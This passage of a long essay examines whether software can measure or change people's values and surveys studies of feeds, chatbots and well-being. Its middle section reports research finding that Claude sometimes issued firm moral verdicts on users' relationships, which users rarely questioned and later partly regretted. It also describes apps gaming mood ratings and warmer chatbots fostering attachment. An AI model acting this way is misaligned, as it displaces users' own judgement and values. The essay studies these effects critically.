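The symbol Σ means adding up the differences for all possible answers. If the model predicts that 60% of a group will say yes and 40% no, but the real figures are 55% and 45%, the error is half of 5 + 5, or 5 percentage points. This means 5% of the predicted answers would have to change to match the real ones.

The small model had an error of 4.5 points on unseen questions from the kind of survey it had trained on. A statistical model that used demographic information had an error of 5.1 points, and using the national figure for every group gave 5.6. On entirely new questions, the small model did worse (4.7 points) than two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5 (3.7) and Claude Opus 5.5 (3.3). The small model's advantage over the statistical model was clearer in predicting the direction in which groups differ, which it got right 84.3% of the time,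 compared with 76.8% for the statistical model.

These are good results for predicting groups, but a model can predict a group's behaviour accurately with little information about anyone in it. If 80 out of 100 lonely people open the feed tonight, a model that gives each of them an 80% chance of doing so is exactly right about the group, but it can't identify the 20 who will phone a friend instead.

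Matching a person's answers may not be enough either. People who say they are talkative may tend to say they enjoy parties, which is part of why psychologists can combine such questions into a score for extraversion. If digital twins gave plausible answers to both questions but those answers were related differently than in people, the same score would mean something different for twins than for people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) therefore tests both how accurate the twins' answers are and whether the items in a personality questionnaire are related in the same way for twins and people.

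Park and colleagues' twins predicted how people would behave in economic games about as well as they predicted survey answers. But a game in a study is very different from an evening at home. A twin built from an interview with the woman might correctly predict that she will say friendship matters most to her, while a twin built from the app's records might correctly predict that she will open the feed tonight. Making either twin more accurate would not show which was closer to her values.

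Two weeks is also a short time, and a twin built today would go out of date if the woman's views changed over the next year.

### How a machine can change what it measures

The machine might also change the woman. Records of her behaviour are especially vulnerable to this, as another part of Allcott and colleagues' experiment shows. They offered some people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use. During the three weeks of payments, they used social media 39% less than the control group. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using it 8% less. If a temporary incentive can weaken a habit for that long, a feature that keeps the woman watching can presumably strengthen one. The app would then count the extra hours as evidence of what she wants.

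She might watch more while caring about her friend as much as ever, because habits are not values. A chatbot could have a deeper effect because people ask it what to think. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers were concerned that a conversation might lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. They call each of these a form of disempowerment.

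On their account, a value judgement is at risk when a user lets the chatbot make it. The woman might ask Claude whether her friend is selfish for never phoning first, and Claude might say yes without asking what she expects from a friend. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged, users often asked whether they had been wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude gave firm verdicts, such as calling someone "toxic", and users rarely disagreed.

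The most serious cases, in which people systematically relied on Claude for moral judgements, made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three kinds of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

These figures describe a potential for harm. To count actual harm, Sharma and colleagues looked for evidence in the conversation, such as a user expressing regret. They found it for false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for actions in 0.018%, and for value judgements in none. That is weak evidence that Claude does not change people's values. If Claude had persuaded the woman to think less of her friend, she would be unlikely to complain, because she would agree with it.

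The cases where people regretted their actions show why a real change in values is so hard to find. Some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then felt that the words were not theirs. One typical comment was "it wasn't me". They could see that something had gone wrong because they still had their own values to judge the messages by. If a writing assistant had changed those values too, they would have been satisfied with the messages.

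People's ratings do not solve this problem. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Conversations in which an action or value judgement had already gone visibly wrong got one much less often. This suggests that people may like having a chatbot decide for them until they see the results. But someone who asks for an opinion has good reason to be pleased when she gets one, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the higher ratings could also reflect a genuine wish to defer.

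Developers often use people's ratings to train chatbots, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind that scores answers during training. The model chose among answers to 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. Its choices made such answers neither much more nor much less common. So this model did not encourage disempowering answers as strongly as the raw ratings might, but did little to discourage them.

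Claude did most of the rating in this study. Sharma and colleagues checked its ratings against human ones and found that they were within one level of each other more than 95% of the time. But there were only four levels, from none to severe, so a "mild" rating would count as close enough to "moderate". The researchers also saw only single conversations, so they could not tell whether someone who accepted Claude's verdict still believed it days later, or whether a sister's verdict would have had the same effect.

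### Passing agreement and lasting change

Only a controlled experiment can show that a machine caused a change. Pixel Envy's *The Political Effects of Twitter’s Feed Algorithm* quotes the results of one of the clearest such experiments, a 2023 trial in which Gauthier and colleagues randomly gave active American users of X either the algorithm's feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm increased engagement and shifted users' political opinions in a conservative direction.

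Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, in which researchers turned the algorithm off, found no political effects. Gauthier and colleagues found the change on X in people for whom they had turned the algorithm on. Both results could be right if an algorithm can change people's opinions but turning it off does not change them back. In that case, the woman could not recover her earlier views just by deleting the app.

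Even so, people can change their opinions about policy without changing their values. Someone who reads more about crime may come to want more police while caring about safety as much as before. A chatbot also works differently from a feed, because it can answer the woman's particular doubts about her friend. The trial on X therefore shows that software can shift what people think over several weeks, but it doesn't show how far a chatbot could shift what they care about.

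People's reactions straight after reading something are even weaker evidence of lasting change. Milli and colleagues found that the algorithm's tweets made people feel worse about the other political party by 0.17 standard deviations, but they asked about each tweet as soon as people had read it. They also cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which Guess and colleagues measured hostility between the parties after two weeks to three months and found no significant effect. The two studies are not directly comparable, but many immediate reactions may fade. When the woman tells a chatbot that it is right about her friend, she may be agreeing only because she wants to go to bed.

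A study that could settle the matter would begin before people started using the chatbot. Researchers would record how each person spent her evenings, what she said mattered to her in an interview, and what limits she set for herself. They would then give the chatbot to half the people, chosen at random. Six months later, they would take the chatbot away for two weeks and repeat all three measurements with everyone.

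If the people with the chatbot came to care less about their friends on all three measures and the others didn't, that would be strong evidence that the chatbot had changed their values. If the change appeared only in their interview answers, they might have picked up the chatbot's way of talking, and if it appeared only in how they spent their evenings, they might have formed a habit. The researchers would also have to allow for ordinary inconsistency. Someone who normally changes 20% of her answers within two weeks shows no sign of new values if she changes 15% of them in six months.

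The same three measurements would also show whether a machine had identified the woman's values. A claim that she values friendship above amusement would deserve considerable trust if it matched what she did when she could plan ahead, if she gave much the same answer months later, and if she still agreed with it after thinking it over without the chatbot. It would deserve much less if it were based only on her hours on the app, or only on what she told the chatbot late at night.

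The researchers would need to interpret her agreement carefully, because new values can lead a person to approve of the change that produced them, as they do for Paul's vampires. They could show her the answers she gave before she had the chatbot and ask which ones she still stood by, and why. But she might prefer her new answers even if they would have dismayed her earlier self. It would therefore help to ask her at the start which changes she would welcome and which she would want to be warned about.

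## Whether tools should be built around love, joy, creativity and peace

Suppose the woman says she would like to become a better friend, and would want a warning if she started to prefer the chatbot to people. A company that knew this could build the app around friendship, or it could build something she can use for any purpose and leave friendship to her. Critics of technology considered this choice long before chatbots existed, and many of them start by observing that a tool can do exactly what its makers intended and still leave its users worse off.

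### Illich and the telephone

In *Tools for Conviviality*, the social critic Illich (1973) argued that useful tools and institutions tend to grow until they defeat their own purpose. He wrote that by about 1913, a patient with a standard disease had a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a medical graduate. By the mid-1950s, he thought, medicine had begun to create new kinds of illness and to make people depend on doctors for things they could do themselves. Life expectancy has risen in most countries since he wrote, partly because of medicine, so he probably overstated the damage. But the pattern fits an app that at first helps people keep up with their friends and later takes up the evenings they would have spent with them.

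Illich called a tool "convivial" if it leaves people free to act on their own ideas. His test has several parts:

- Anybody can easily use the tool, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose they have chosen.
- One person's use does not stop others from using it equally.
- Nobody needs a certificate to use it.
- Its existence does not oblige anyone to use it.

His example was the telephone. Anyone with a coin could call whomever they liked to do business, express love or pick a quarrel, and no official could decide what they said.

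The woman's feed is easy to use and requires no certificate, but the company's software chooses each video. She may also feel obliged to use it, since many of the students Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed stayed on TikTok or Instagram for fear of missing out. A chatbot is closer to the telephone because she can ask it for almost anything, although a company still decides how to train it.

Illich distinguished joy from pleasure, and thought that the more creative people's activities are, the more joy they find in them. He therefore wanted communities to limit tools through politics, rather than engineers to produce joy. The limits were meant to protect survival, justice and work that people define for themselves. He would have allowed some tools that failed his test. Even television could stay, as long as society did not force everyone to watch it.

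### Borgmann and the wood stove

In *The Difference Between Things and Devices*, a chapter from a 1984 book, the philosopher Borgmann looked at what people lose when a tool makes life easier. A century earlier, a family in Montana had to fell trees, split logs and light a fire every morning to keep warm. The stove also gave them a gathering place and shared work. In Borgmann's description, the mother built the fire, the children kept the firebox full and the father cut the wood. Central heating supplies the warmth without any of this, through machinery the family can ignore.

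Borgmann calls the stove a "thing" and the heating plant a "device". A device delivers one commodity, such as warmth, and makes it instant, safe, easy and available everywhere. A thing draws people into using their bodies and skills, often together.

Borgmann's main evidence is a memoir by George Sturt, who ran a wheelwright's shop in England as machines were replacing hand tools. Sturt wrote that the machines made the results more certain but the work duller, and that no wage could buy back the satisfaction his men had taken in handling timber and iron. But Sturt owned the shop, and his men might have preferred the higher wages. The mother in Montana might also have been delighted with central heating. Borgmann grants that people often found such work a burden, and in *The Moral Complexion of Consumption* he recommends accepting devices in some areas of life and making room in others for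 "focal things and practices", such as cooking and eating a meal together.

Borgmann's argument is stronger for company than for heating. Central heating removes the work of heating a house but provides the same warmth. A chatbot can similarly provide company at any hour without needing help in return, but removing the demands of friendship may change the friendship, because being needed is part of having a friend.

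Borgmann also counts the telephone as a device, because it delivers communication. Illich judges it differently because he asks who chooses the purpose, while Borgmann asks how fully the activity engages a person. Phoning a friend takes almost no effort, though the friend may ask a great deal of the caller.

### Building values into a design

Illich and Borgmann give engineers little to do on a Monday morning. Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed a method for that, which they call value sensitive design. Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, describe three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat as the work goes on:

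- In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the system will affect, which values are at stake and what those values mean.
- In an empirical investigation, they observe, interview or survey people, and look for differences between what people say and what they do.
- In a technical investigation, they study how the features of a system help or hinder particular values, or build new features that support them.

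The woman's friend is an "indirect stakeholder", someone who is affected by a system without using it. If the app prompts the woman to phone her friend every night at nine, the friend's evenings change too.

One of the case studies concerns cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser. The researchers first worked out that informed consent requires disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and a clear chance to agree or decline. They then examined how two leading browsers had changed between 1995 and 1999. Both had improved, but by default they still accepted every cookie without telling the user. So the researchers modified another browser, Mozilla, to list each cookie in a sidebar as a site set it, with third-party cookies in red.

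Their tests with users added a requirement nobody had thought of at the start. Asking for consent must not distract people too much, because people who face constant requests start answering them by rote, as often happens with cookie banners.

The method is better at finding conflicts between values than at settling them. When supporting one value means undermining another, Friedman and colleagues recommend discussion among the people affected. They also acknowledge that values may conflict with a company's economic aims, in which case designers can at least show that a better alternative exists. A designer could follow every step for the woman's app and still fail to persuade the people who sell the advertising.

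### Flourishing and the direction of AI

A stronger claim is that tools ought to serve good human lives, and that people can reason about what such lives contain. Ober and Tasioulas defend this view in *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (2024). They argue that people flourish by using their capacities for reason, communication and life with others, and that AI systems should be "intelligent tools" that help them do so. They object to AI that systematically replaces people in work, art, politics or personal relationships, and they think a chatbot should not be anybody's friend.

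The proposal to build tools around love, joy, creativity and peace does not involve engineers finding a formula for flourishing and maximising it. A good life can include knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure, and no common scale measures them all. Two people can balance these goods differently without either being wrong, so a research scientist and a care worker may both live well.

Ober and Tasioulas think governments and companies often avoid the question of ends by talking about growth and innovation. Selling addictive drugs can produce growth, and a new weapon of mass destruction would be an innovation. They also describe a lecture by Demis Hassabis, founder of the AI company DeepMind, about a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Towards the end, Hassabis said he would turn to ethical issues such as privacy. They reply that the lecture had been about ethics from the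 start, because health and scientific understanding are among the great goods of human life.

The economist Daron Acemoglu makes a similar complaint in a 2026 column in Mint, prompted by a papal encyclical on AI. He writes that almost no one is asking what purpose AI should serve. He exaggerates, since Wiener raised the question in 1960, but he is right that companies and journalists pay far more attention to which laboratory is ahead.

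Acemoglu objects to building machines that can do everything a person can. He would rather have AI do what people can't, to help people do more. An electrician might use it to diagnose a fault, and a teacher to adapt lessons to each pupil. He compares this to basketball, where the Chicago Bulls of the 1990s won because their players had different skills and did not imitate one another. Defenders of automation say governments can share out its gains afterwards. Acemoglu answers that four decades of digital automation concentrated the gains at the top and did little for productivity.

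Part of his argument depends on what AI can't yet do, such as learn from a few examples as people can, and could soon be out of date. His question about purpose would still matter if machines could do everything. He writes mainly about jobs, but the same distinction can apply to the woman's evenings. A chatbot that takes the friend's place imitates what a person already does, whereas one that finds an evening when both women are free helps them do more of it.

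### The case for leaving ends to the user

Many people would rather have tools that do what they are told. They argue that thoughtful people disagree about how much a good life needs company, ambition, religion or calm, even after hearing one another's reasons. A designer who builds one answer into a tool that millions use imposes it on everyone who holds another. Suppose a novelist uses the same app as the woman but wants her evenings alone. If the designers built it around friendship, it would keep reminding her to see her friends while she was trying to write.

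People in the surveys ranked family, health and material security above love, joy, creativity and peace, so even a company that built its products around those last four would be choosing priorities for its users.

A related but separate worry is paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choices for her own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may advise and persuade an adult for her own good but may not compel her. A user usually knows her own circumstances better than a designer does. The woman may be avoiding her friend because of a quarrel that the app has no record of. Even when the designer is right, the user may reasonably resent being managed.

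The telephone is the best evidence against building tools around values such as love and peace. People have used it to court, to console and to make peace, and its engineers did not have to decide which of these uses mattered most. If they had designed it to encourage loving conversations, it would have been less useful for business and quarrels, and quite possibly for expressing love as well.

John Rawls, the most influential defender of this kind of neutrality, was writing about the state, which can punish people. A company may openly sell a meditation app built around calm, because buyers choose that end for themselves and can delete the app. The argument for neutrality is stronger for products people can't easily leave, such as a network all their friends use or a general chatbot they need for work.

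Ober and Tasioulas reject Rawls's neutrality but accept much of what motivates it. They side with liberals such as Mill, T. H. Green and Joseph Raz, who thought that the state should promote flourishing and that freedom is an important part of it. Nobody becomes generous by being forced to give, so a tool that compelled the woman to be a good friend would defeat its purpose. McCord's *Tool or Tyrant*, a speech at a conference that Ober and Tasioulas organised, also combines Aristotelian ethics with a defence of liberal freedom.

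This removes the threat of compulsion but leaves a disagreement. If someone thinks carefully and decides she wants a chatbot for company, a defender of neutrality would give her one. Ober and Tasioulas would say she is mistaken about what kind of thing can be a friend. Even if they are right, a firm that acted on their view would be overruling her.

### Whether any design is neutral

Advocates of designing tools for particular ends often reply that designers impose values whatever they do. Brey (2009) defends the view that technologies can have values embedded in them. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, argues that AI should serve the user's own goals, but warns that people can come to depend on both their tools and the logic built into them.

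Defaults show why a designer can't avoid choosing. When a video ends, either the next one starts and the viewer has to act to stop watching, or it doesn't and she has to act to continue. Browser makers in the 1990s had the same choice about cookies, and their default favoured websites over users' privacy.

What designers choose to measure can have the same effect. UrbanSim, another of Friedman and colleagues' case studies, is a simulation that helps citizens and planners compare plans for roads and housing. Modelling walking trips requires a much finer map than modelling car trips. If the programmers had used the coarser map to save effort, people who wanted walkable neighbourhoods could not have seen how each plan would affect them, and the software would have favoured drivers without anybody intending it.

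These examples show that a tool can't avoid affecting people's ends. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impracticable for the state too, and he defended neutrality of aim, which means not setting out to favour one view of the good life. A designer who can't be perfectly neutral still isn't entitled to promote whatever ends she likes, just as a referee who can't avoid mistakes isn't entitled to pick the winner.

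UrbanSim's designers deliberately built in a few values, including fairness and support for democracy, because people with different aims had to use the system together. They left other values to the users, who could choose from many indicators, such as how much rural land a plan would use up. The designers decided to model walking for the sake of fairness, not because they believed people ought to walk more.

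How far a designer can leave the choice of purpose to the user also depends on the tool. Friedman and colleagues note that a screwdriver suits some uses better than others, but that what people do with it depends on their goals. A screwdriver does nothing until somebody picks it up, whereas a feed has to select the next video. Software that learns how to select needs a reward function, so somebody must decide what counts as a good choice. A chatbot falls in between, because the user decides what to ask but the question doesn't determine whether the answer will be candid or flattering. The argument for leaving purposes to the user is strong for telephones and much weaker for feeds, unless users can say what the feed should aim for.

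### Joy as a by-product

Even if everyone agreed that the app should bring the woman joy, it might not be able to do so by aiming at joy. In *States that are essentially by-products*, Jon Elster, who also wrote about adaptive preferences, describes states that can come about only through actions people take for other ends, because trying to produce them prevents them. A chapter with the same title gives spontaneity as an example. Someone who is trying hard to be spontaneous is watching herself, which prevents her from being spontaneous.

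Love, joy, creativity and peace differ in how well people can achieve them by aiming at them directly. People can't love someone by deciding to, and a person who keeps checking whether she feels joyful is unlikely to feel it. A painter who thinks mainly about being creative may paint worse than one who thinks about the light on the wall. People who strain after inner peace often don't find it. Peace between countries is easier to pursue directly, because diplomats can aim at a ceasefire and get one.

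Elster's point applies most clearly to people who try to bring about a state in themselves. Other people can sometimes do it for them, as a comedian often does by making an audience laugh, so a designer could perhaps produce joy in the woman that she could not produce herself. But some kinds of joy depend on what she believes about their source. She may be delighted when her friend phones unexpectedly, but much less so if she learns that the app prompted the call because her own mood score had dropped.

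The woman can still plan a dinner, invite people who like each other and put away her phone. She can't schedule the moment when everyone forgets the time, but it is more likely to come at the dinner than on her sofa. Illich similarly tied joy to creative activity, in which people usually have their minds on what they are making.

### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them to control the economy. The general version, now called Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops tracking what it measured once people use it as a target. Illich had noticed something similar in schools. Societies set up schools so that people would learn, then came to treat years of schooling as learning itself.

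To see how this works, suppose the company asks users every night how happy they are and tests many versions of the app. It compares each version with the average one:

rating = real improvement + error

The error includes everything else that affects the answer, such as the weather or a wish to be polite. If real improvement and error are unrelated and both follow the usual bell curve, then on average:

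real improvement = rating × V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance (spread) of the real improvement across versions, and E is the variance of the error. If the two are equal, a version that scores 2 points above average improves people's lives by only about 1 point more than average. The company has overestimated its success, but it has still probably chosen a better version than average.

The problem becomes serious when the software can change the error in the ratings. It might learn to ask the question just after a funny video, or to skip the nights when the woman has been crying. Her ratings would then rise while her life stayed the same or got worse, and they would become a less reliable measure of her life the more the software optimized for them.

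Measures can still be useful despite Goodhart's law if they are used carefully. The company could keep the app from learning from answers to the happiness question and have outside researchers ask a random sample of users that question a few times a year. The answers would still contain errors, but the app could not learn to produce those errors.

### Three versions of the app

The company could give the woman's app any of three targets:

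| Target | What it has in its favour | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | It is easy to record, and it pays for a free service through advertising | Tiredness and habit raise the total as well as enjoyment |
| Reported happiness | It asks the woman herself | The app can learn to improve her answers without improving her life |
| Calls to her friend | It supports something she says she values | She may make short, dutiful calls, and her friend may grow tired of them |

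An app that maximises the time the woman spends on it is the hardest to defend, because that goal is the company's and not hers. It may still look neutral, since she can watch whatever she likes. Someone who thinks that tools should leave the choice of goals to their users has as much reason to object to it as Ober and Tasioulas do.

Maximising reported happiness is better, but happiness is only one part of a good life. Suppose the friend's mother is dying. A call would leave the woman sad, and she would rate the evening 4 out of 10, compared with 7 for an evening of videos. The app would therefore offer her videos on the night her friend most needed the call, and it would give no weight to the friend, who is not a user.

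The calls themselves are a better target, but they aren't the same as the friendship. If the app rewards her for making ten calls a month, it turns an act of affection into a quota. A reminder need not spoil the affection, since people who put birthdays in their calendars still mean it when they call. But a reminder she didn't ask for would come from someone else's idea of how she should live.

The woman could avoid much of this by setting the purpose herself. When she is rested, she might program the app to stop the videos at nine on weekdays and show her friend's number instead. She could change the setting whenever she liked, though the change might take effect a day later, as in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. The app would not need to count her calls or score her mood. After a month, it could show one prompt to keep or end the arrangement. This comes close to passing Illich's test,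 and it supports friendship without requiring the company to decide how much friendship she ought to want.

Such an app protects the conditions in which joy arises rather than aiming at joy itself. An app that aimed at joy would be tuned to raise some measure of it, and so would run into both Elster's problem and Goodhart's. Protecting the conditions mostly means leaving people time, quiet, energy and one another's company, and removing features that take these away. Illich proposed limits on tools for much the same reason, and Ober and Tasioulas say that a political community should provide the conditions for flourishing.

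A tool built around creativity could be software that helps a songwriter record and rearrange her ideas but does not finish the song unless she asks. One built around love might be a messaging service that delivers messages without rewarding people for sending them every day.

Designers still have to decide which conditions matter, and they can get that wrong. Free evenings suit the woman because she has a friend to phone. If her friends had all moved away, an app that switched itself off at nine would leave her alone. She might then need a tool that told her about a local choir, even if she had stopped asking for company, and let her decline.

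## What happened when AI was used for companionship, well-being, creativity and agreement

Sending the woman to a choir might not make her less lonely, and the app's designers would need a trial to find out. Researchers have now tested AI for purposes close to love, joy, creativity and peace. They could not measure those ends directly, so they measured loneliness, symptoms of depression, ratings of stories, and agreement within a group instead.

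### Companionship

The usual measure of companionship is a loneliness questionnaire, with statements such as "I am no longer close to anyone". A low score means the user feels connected to other people, though she may not love any of them. Only the user fills in the questionnaire, so it can't show whether her friends feel neglected.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. On average, people became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so something else, such as the season or the holidays,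 might have caused both changes.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers allowed for how lonely, sociable or dependent they had been earlier. But participants chose how long to use it, so something else could explain the link. For example, someone whose friend moved away during the study might have become lonelier and used the chatbot more, without either causing the other. The randomised comparisons are better evidence of cause, and their effects were small. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were a little less lonely than people who typed, though this advantage disappeared with heavy use. People assigned personal topics were a little lonelier than people who chose their own. The average participant used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, far less than someone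 who spends four evenings out of five on an app.

Two later trials included people who were not given a chatbot. In Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day for 21 days chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reported that, four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. This is some reassurance about addiction, but people paid to try Replika may respond differently from people who sought it out.

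The second trial involved 296 students in their first semester at university. Every day for two weeks, each of them either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam improved students' moods more than journaling did, but it was no better at reducing their loneliness.

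Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that students missed the chance to give something back, since they were more likely to return a person's care than Sam's. Nicholas Epley, a psychologist, told Fortune (2026) that a chatbot does not give people the sense of being known by another person. Both explanations are plausible, but the trial did not test them separately. Students might also meet a fellow student in person. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, points out that students have many chances to meet people, so a chatbot might do more for an isolated elderly person.

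### Warmer chatbots

Some chatbots behave much more like friends than others, and Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether this matters. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues found a direction in those numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as humour, simulated emotion and signs of personal interest in the user. They then adjusted the model, Llama-3.1-70B, like this:

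new internal state = usual internal state + λ × relationship-seeking direction

When λ (lambda) is 0, the model behaves as usual. At +1 it is the warmest and most sociable version the researchers made, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points, because people had grown tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. Yet the warm versions left people sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between "wanting" and "liking", a pattern psychologists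 have studied in addiction.

About 23% of participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. Some people would show that pattern just because their answers varied from week to week, so comparing warm and cold versions of the AI is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, it was one more for every 11.

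The warm versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health compared with the cold ones. The estimated difference in emotional health was close to zero, and precise enough that a true difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations is unlikely. This is good evidence that making a chatbot friendlier doesn't make its users much healthier within a month. The comparison can't show whether chatbots in general affect health, because everyone in it used one.

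The researchers also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that each year's models were more relationship-seeking than the last. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as Llama with λ at 0.28. Attachment peaked with λ at 0.5, so a company that made its chatbot slightly warmer than the typical 2025 model might increase people's attachment without helping them.

### Two weeks without AI

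In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services.

During the trial, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, a small effect, enough to move someone of average loneliness past about 4% of the group. People in the two-week group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, and they worked no less. In a survey two weeks after the trial, when they were free to use AI again, they were 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group.

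Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, not for company. Some said that without it they asked family for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. Someone who asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg has one less reason to ring a friend, even if the chatbot isn't friendly. But only 7.7% of people's comments explicitly described turning to others for help they would have sought from AI, and 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives.

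Participants knew whether they had given up AI for one day or two weeks, and people who make a sacrifice may expect to feel better. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), although the results were similar when Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this. Their finding is still more consistent with the other trials than it seems, because someone who tries a chatbot for ten minutes a day has little time to stop asking her friends for things, whereas established users may have dropped many such habits. Giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held their accounts longer, but not among people who used it for more minutes each day.

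### Well-being

Clinical trials of well-being mostly measure how unwell people are. The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot used a questionnaire that scores symptoms of depression from 0 to 27. A person who scores 0 has none of those symptoms but may not be joyful.

For that trial, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating. They gave 106 of them a chatbot called Therabot, which they had trained on dialogues written to simulate cognitive behavioural therapy, and had the other 104 wait eight weeks for it. After four weeks, depression scores had dropped by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 in the waiting group, so Therabot accounted for about 3.5 points of the drop, according to figures in Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Four weeks later,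 symptoms were still lower in the Therabot group, whose members could still use the app but no longer received prompts to do so.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) emphasises that symptoms fell by 51% among people with depression. That figure includes any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. Jacobson, the senior author, compares the results with those of outpatient therapy, but nobody in the trial was assigned to a therapist. The researchers reviewed conversations and were ready to step in if someone seemed suicidal, safeguards that an ordinary app might not offer. Heinz said that no generative AI was ready to operate unsupervised in mental health.

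A larger trial in Israel did include human therapy. Anat Shoshani and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed students to three months with the conversational AI platform Kai, weekly group therapy with a psychologist, or a waiting list. The Kai group's anxiety score fell from 7.27 to 6.28 and was 6.16 three months later, according to Vidal's *Bénéfices d'une IA conversationnelle sur les symptômes anxieux et le bienêtre d'étudiants*. When treatment ended, the Kai group had an advantage of 2.17 points over group therapy and 2.15 over the waiting list.

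Kai's advantage over group therapy was almost identical to its advantage over waiting, so group therapy apparently did no more for anxiety than waiting did. Outperforming it is therefore less impressive than outperforming effective human therapy. Anxiety also rose in both other groups, which accounts for about half of Kai's advantage. The difference in depression was not significant once the researchers adjusted for other factors. But students with Kai reported better well-being and more satisfaction with their lives, which are closer to joy than a lack of symptoms is.

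Other trials have been less encouraging. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT and questionnaires alone among 185 adults over three weeks. Depression fell with both chatbots, but the study found no significant difference between them and no significant effect on anxiety or well-being. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, reports no benefit for people around the time of a birth.

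Therapy chatbots have done better in trials than companion chatbots, perhaps because they give people exercises to practise instead of just keeping them company. But the comparison is unfair because the therapy trials recruited people with symptoms, who had more room to improve. Therabot's results don't show that it would help someone who is lonely but not depressed. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, giving up AI made no significant difference to emotional state or general well-being.

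### Creativity

Researchers usually measure creativity by asking people to rate a story or idea. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that readers rated stories as more creative when the writers had received story ideas from AI, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

Suppose the woman asks a chatbot for ideas for a toast at her friend's birthday. Her toast will probably be better, and the guests will have no reason to mind if women in other cities give similar ones. But someone who heard many of these toasts might notice that they were alike.

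Other researchers have found the same kind of loss. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites Moon, Green and Kushlev, who found that human essays added about two to eight times as much to the variety of a collection as GPT-4's essays did. To measure variety, researchers often use a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compare each pair:

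similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists. The top of the fraction multiplies their matching numbers and adds up the results, while the bottom corrects for the lists' overall size. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled five datasets in this way and found that AI-generated ideas were more alike than human ones in all five. The average difference in similarity was 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.14). If two human ideas typically scored 0.40, two AI ideas would score about 0.49. The effect ranged from small in one dataset to very large in another, so the average isn't a reliable forecast for any particular task. The AI ideas came from GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now old models.

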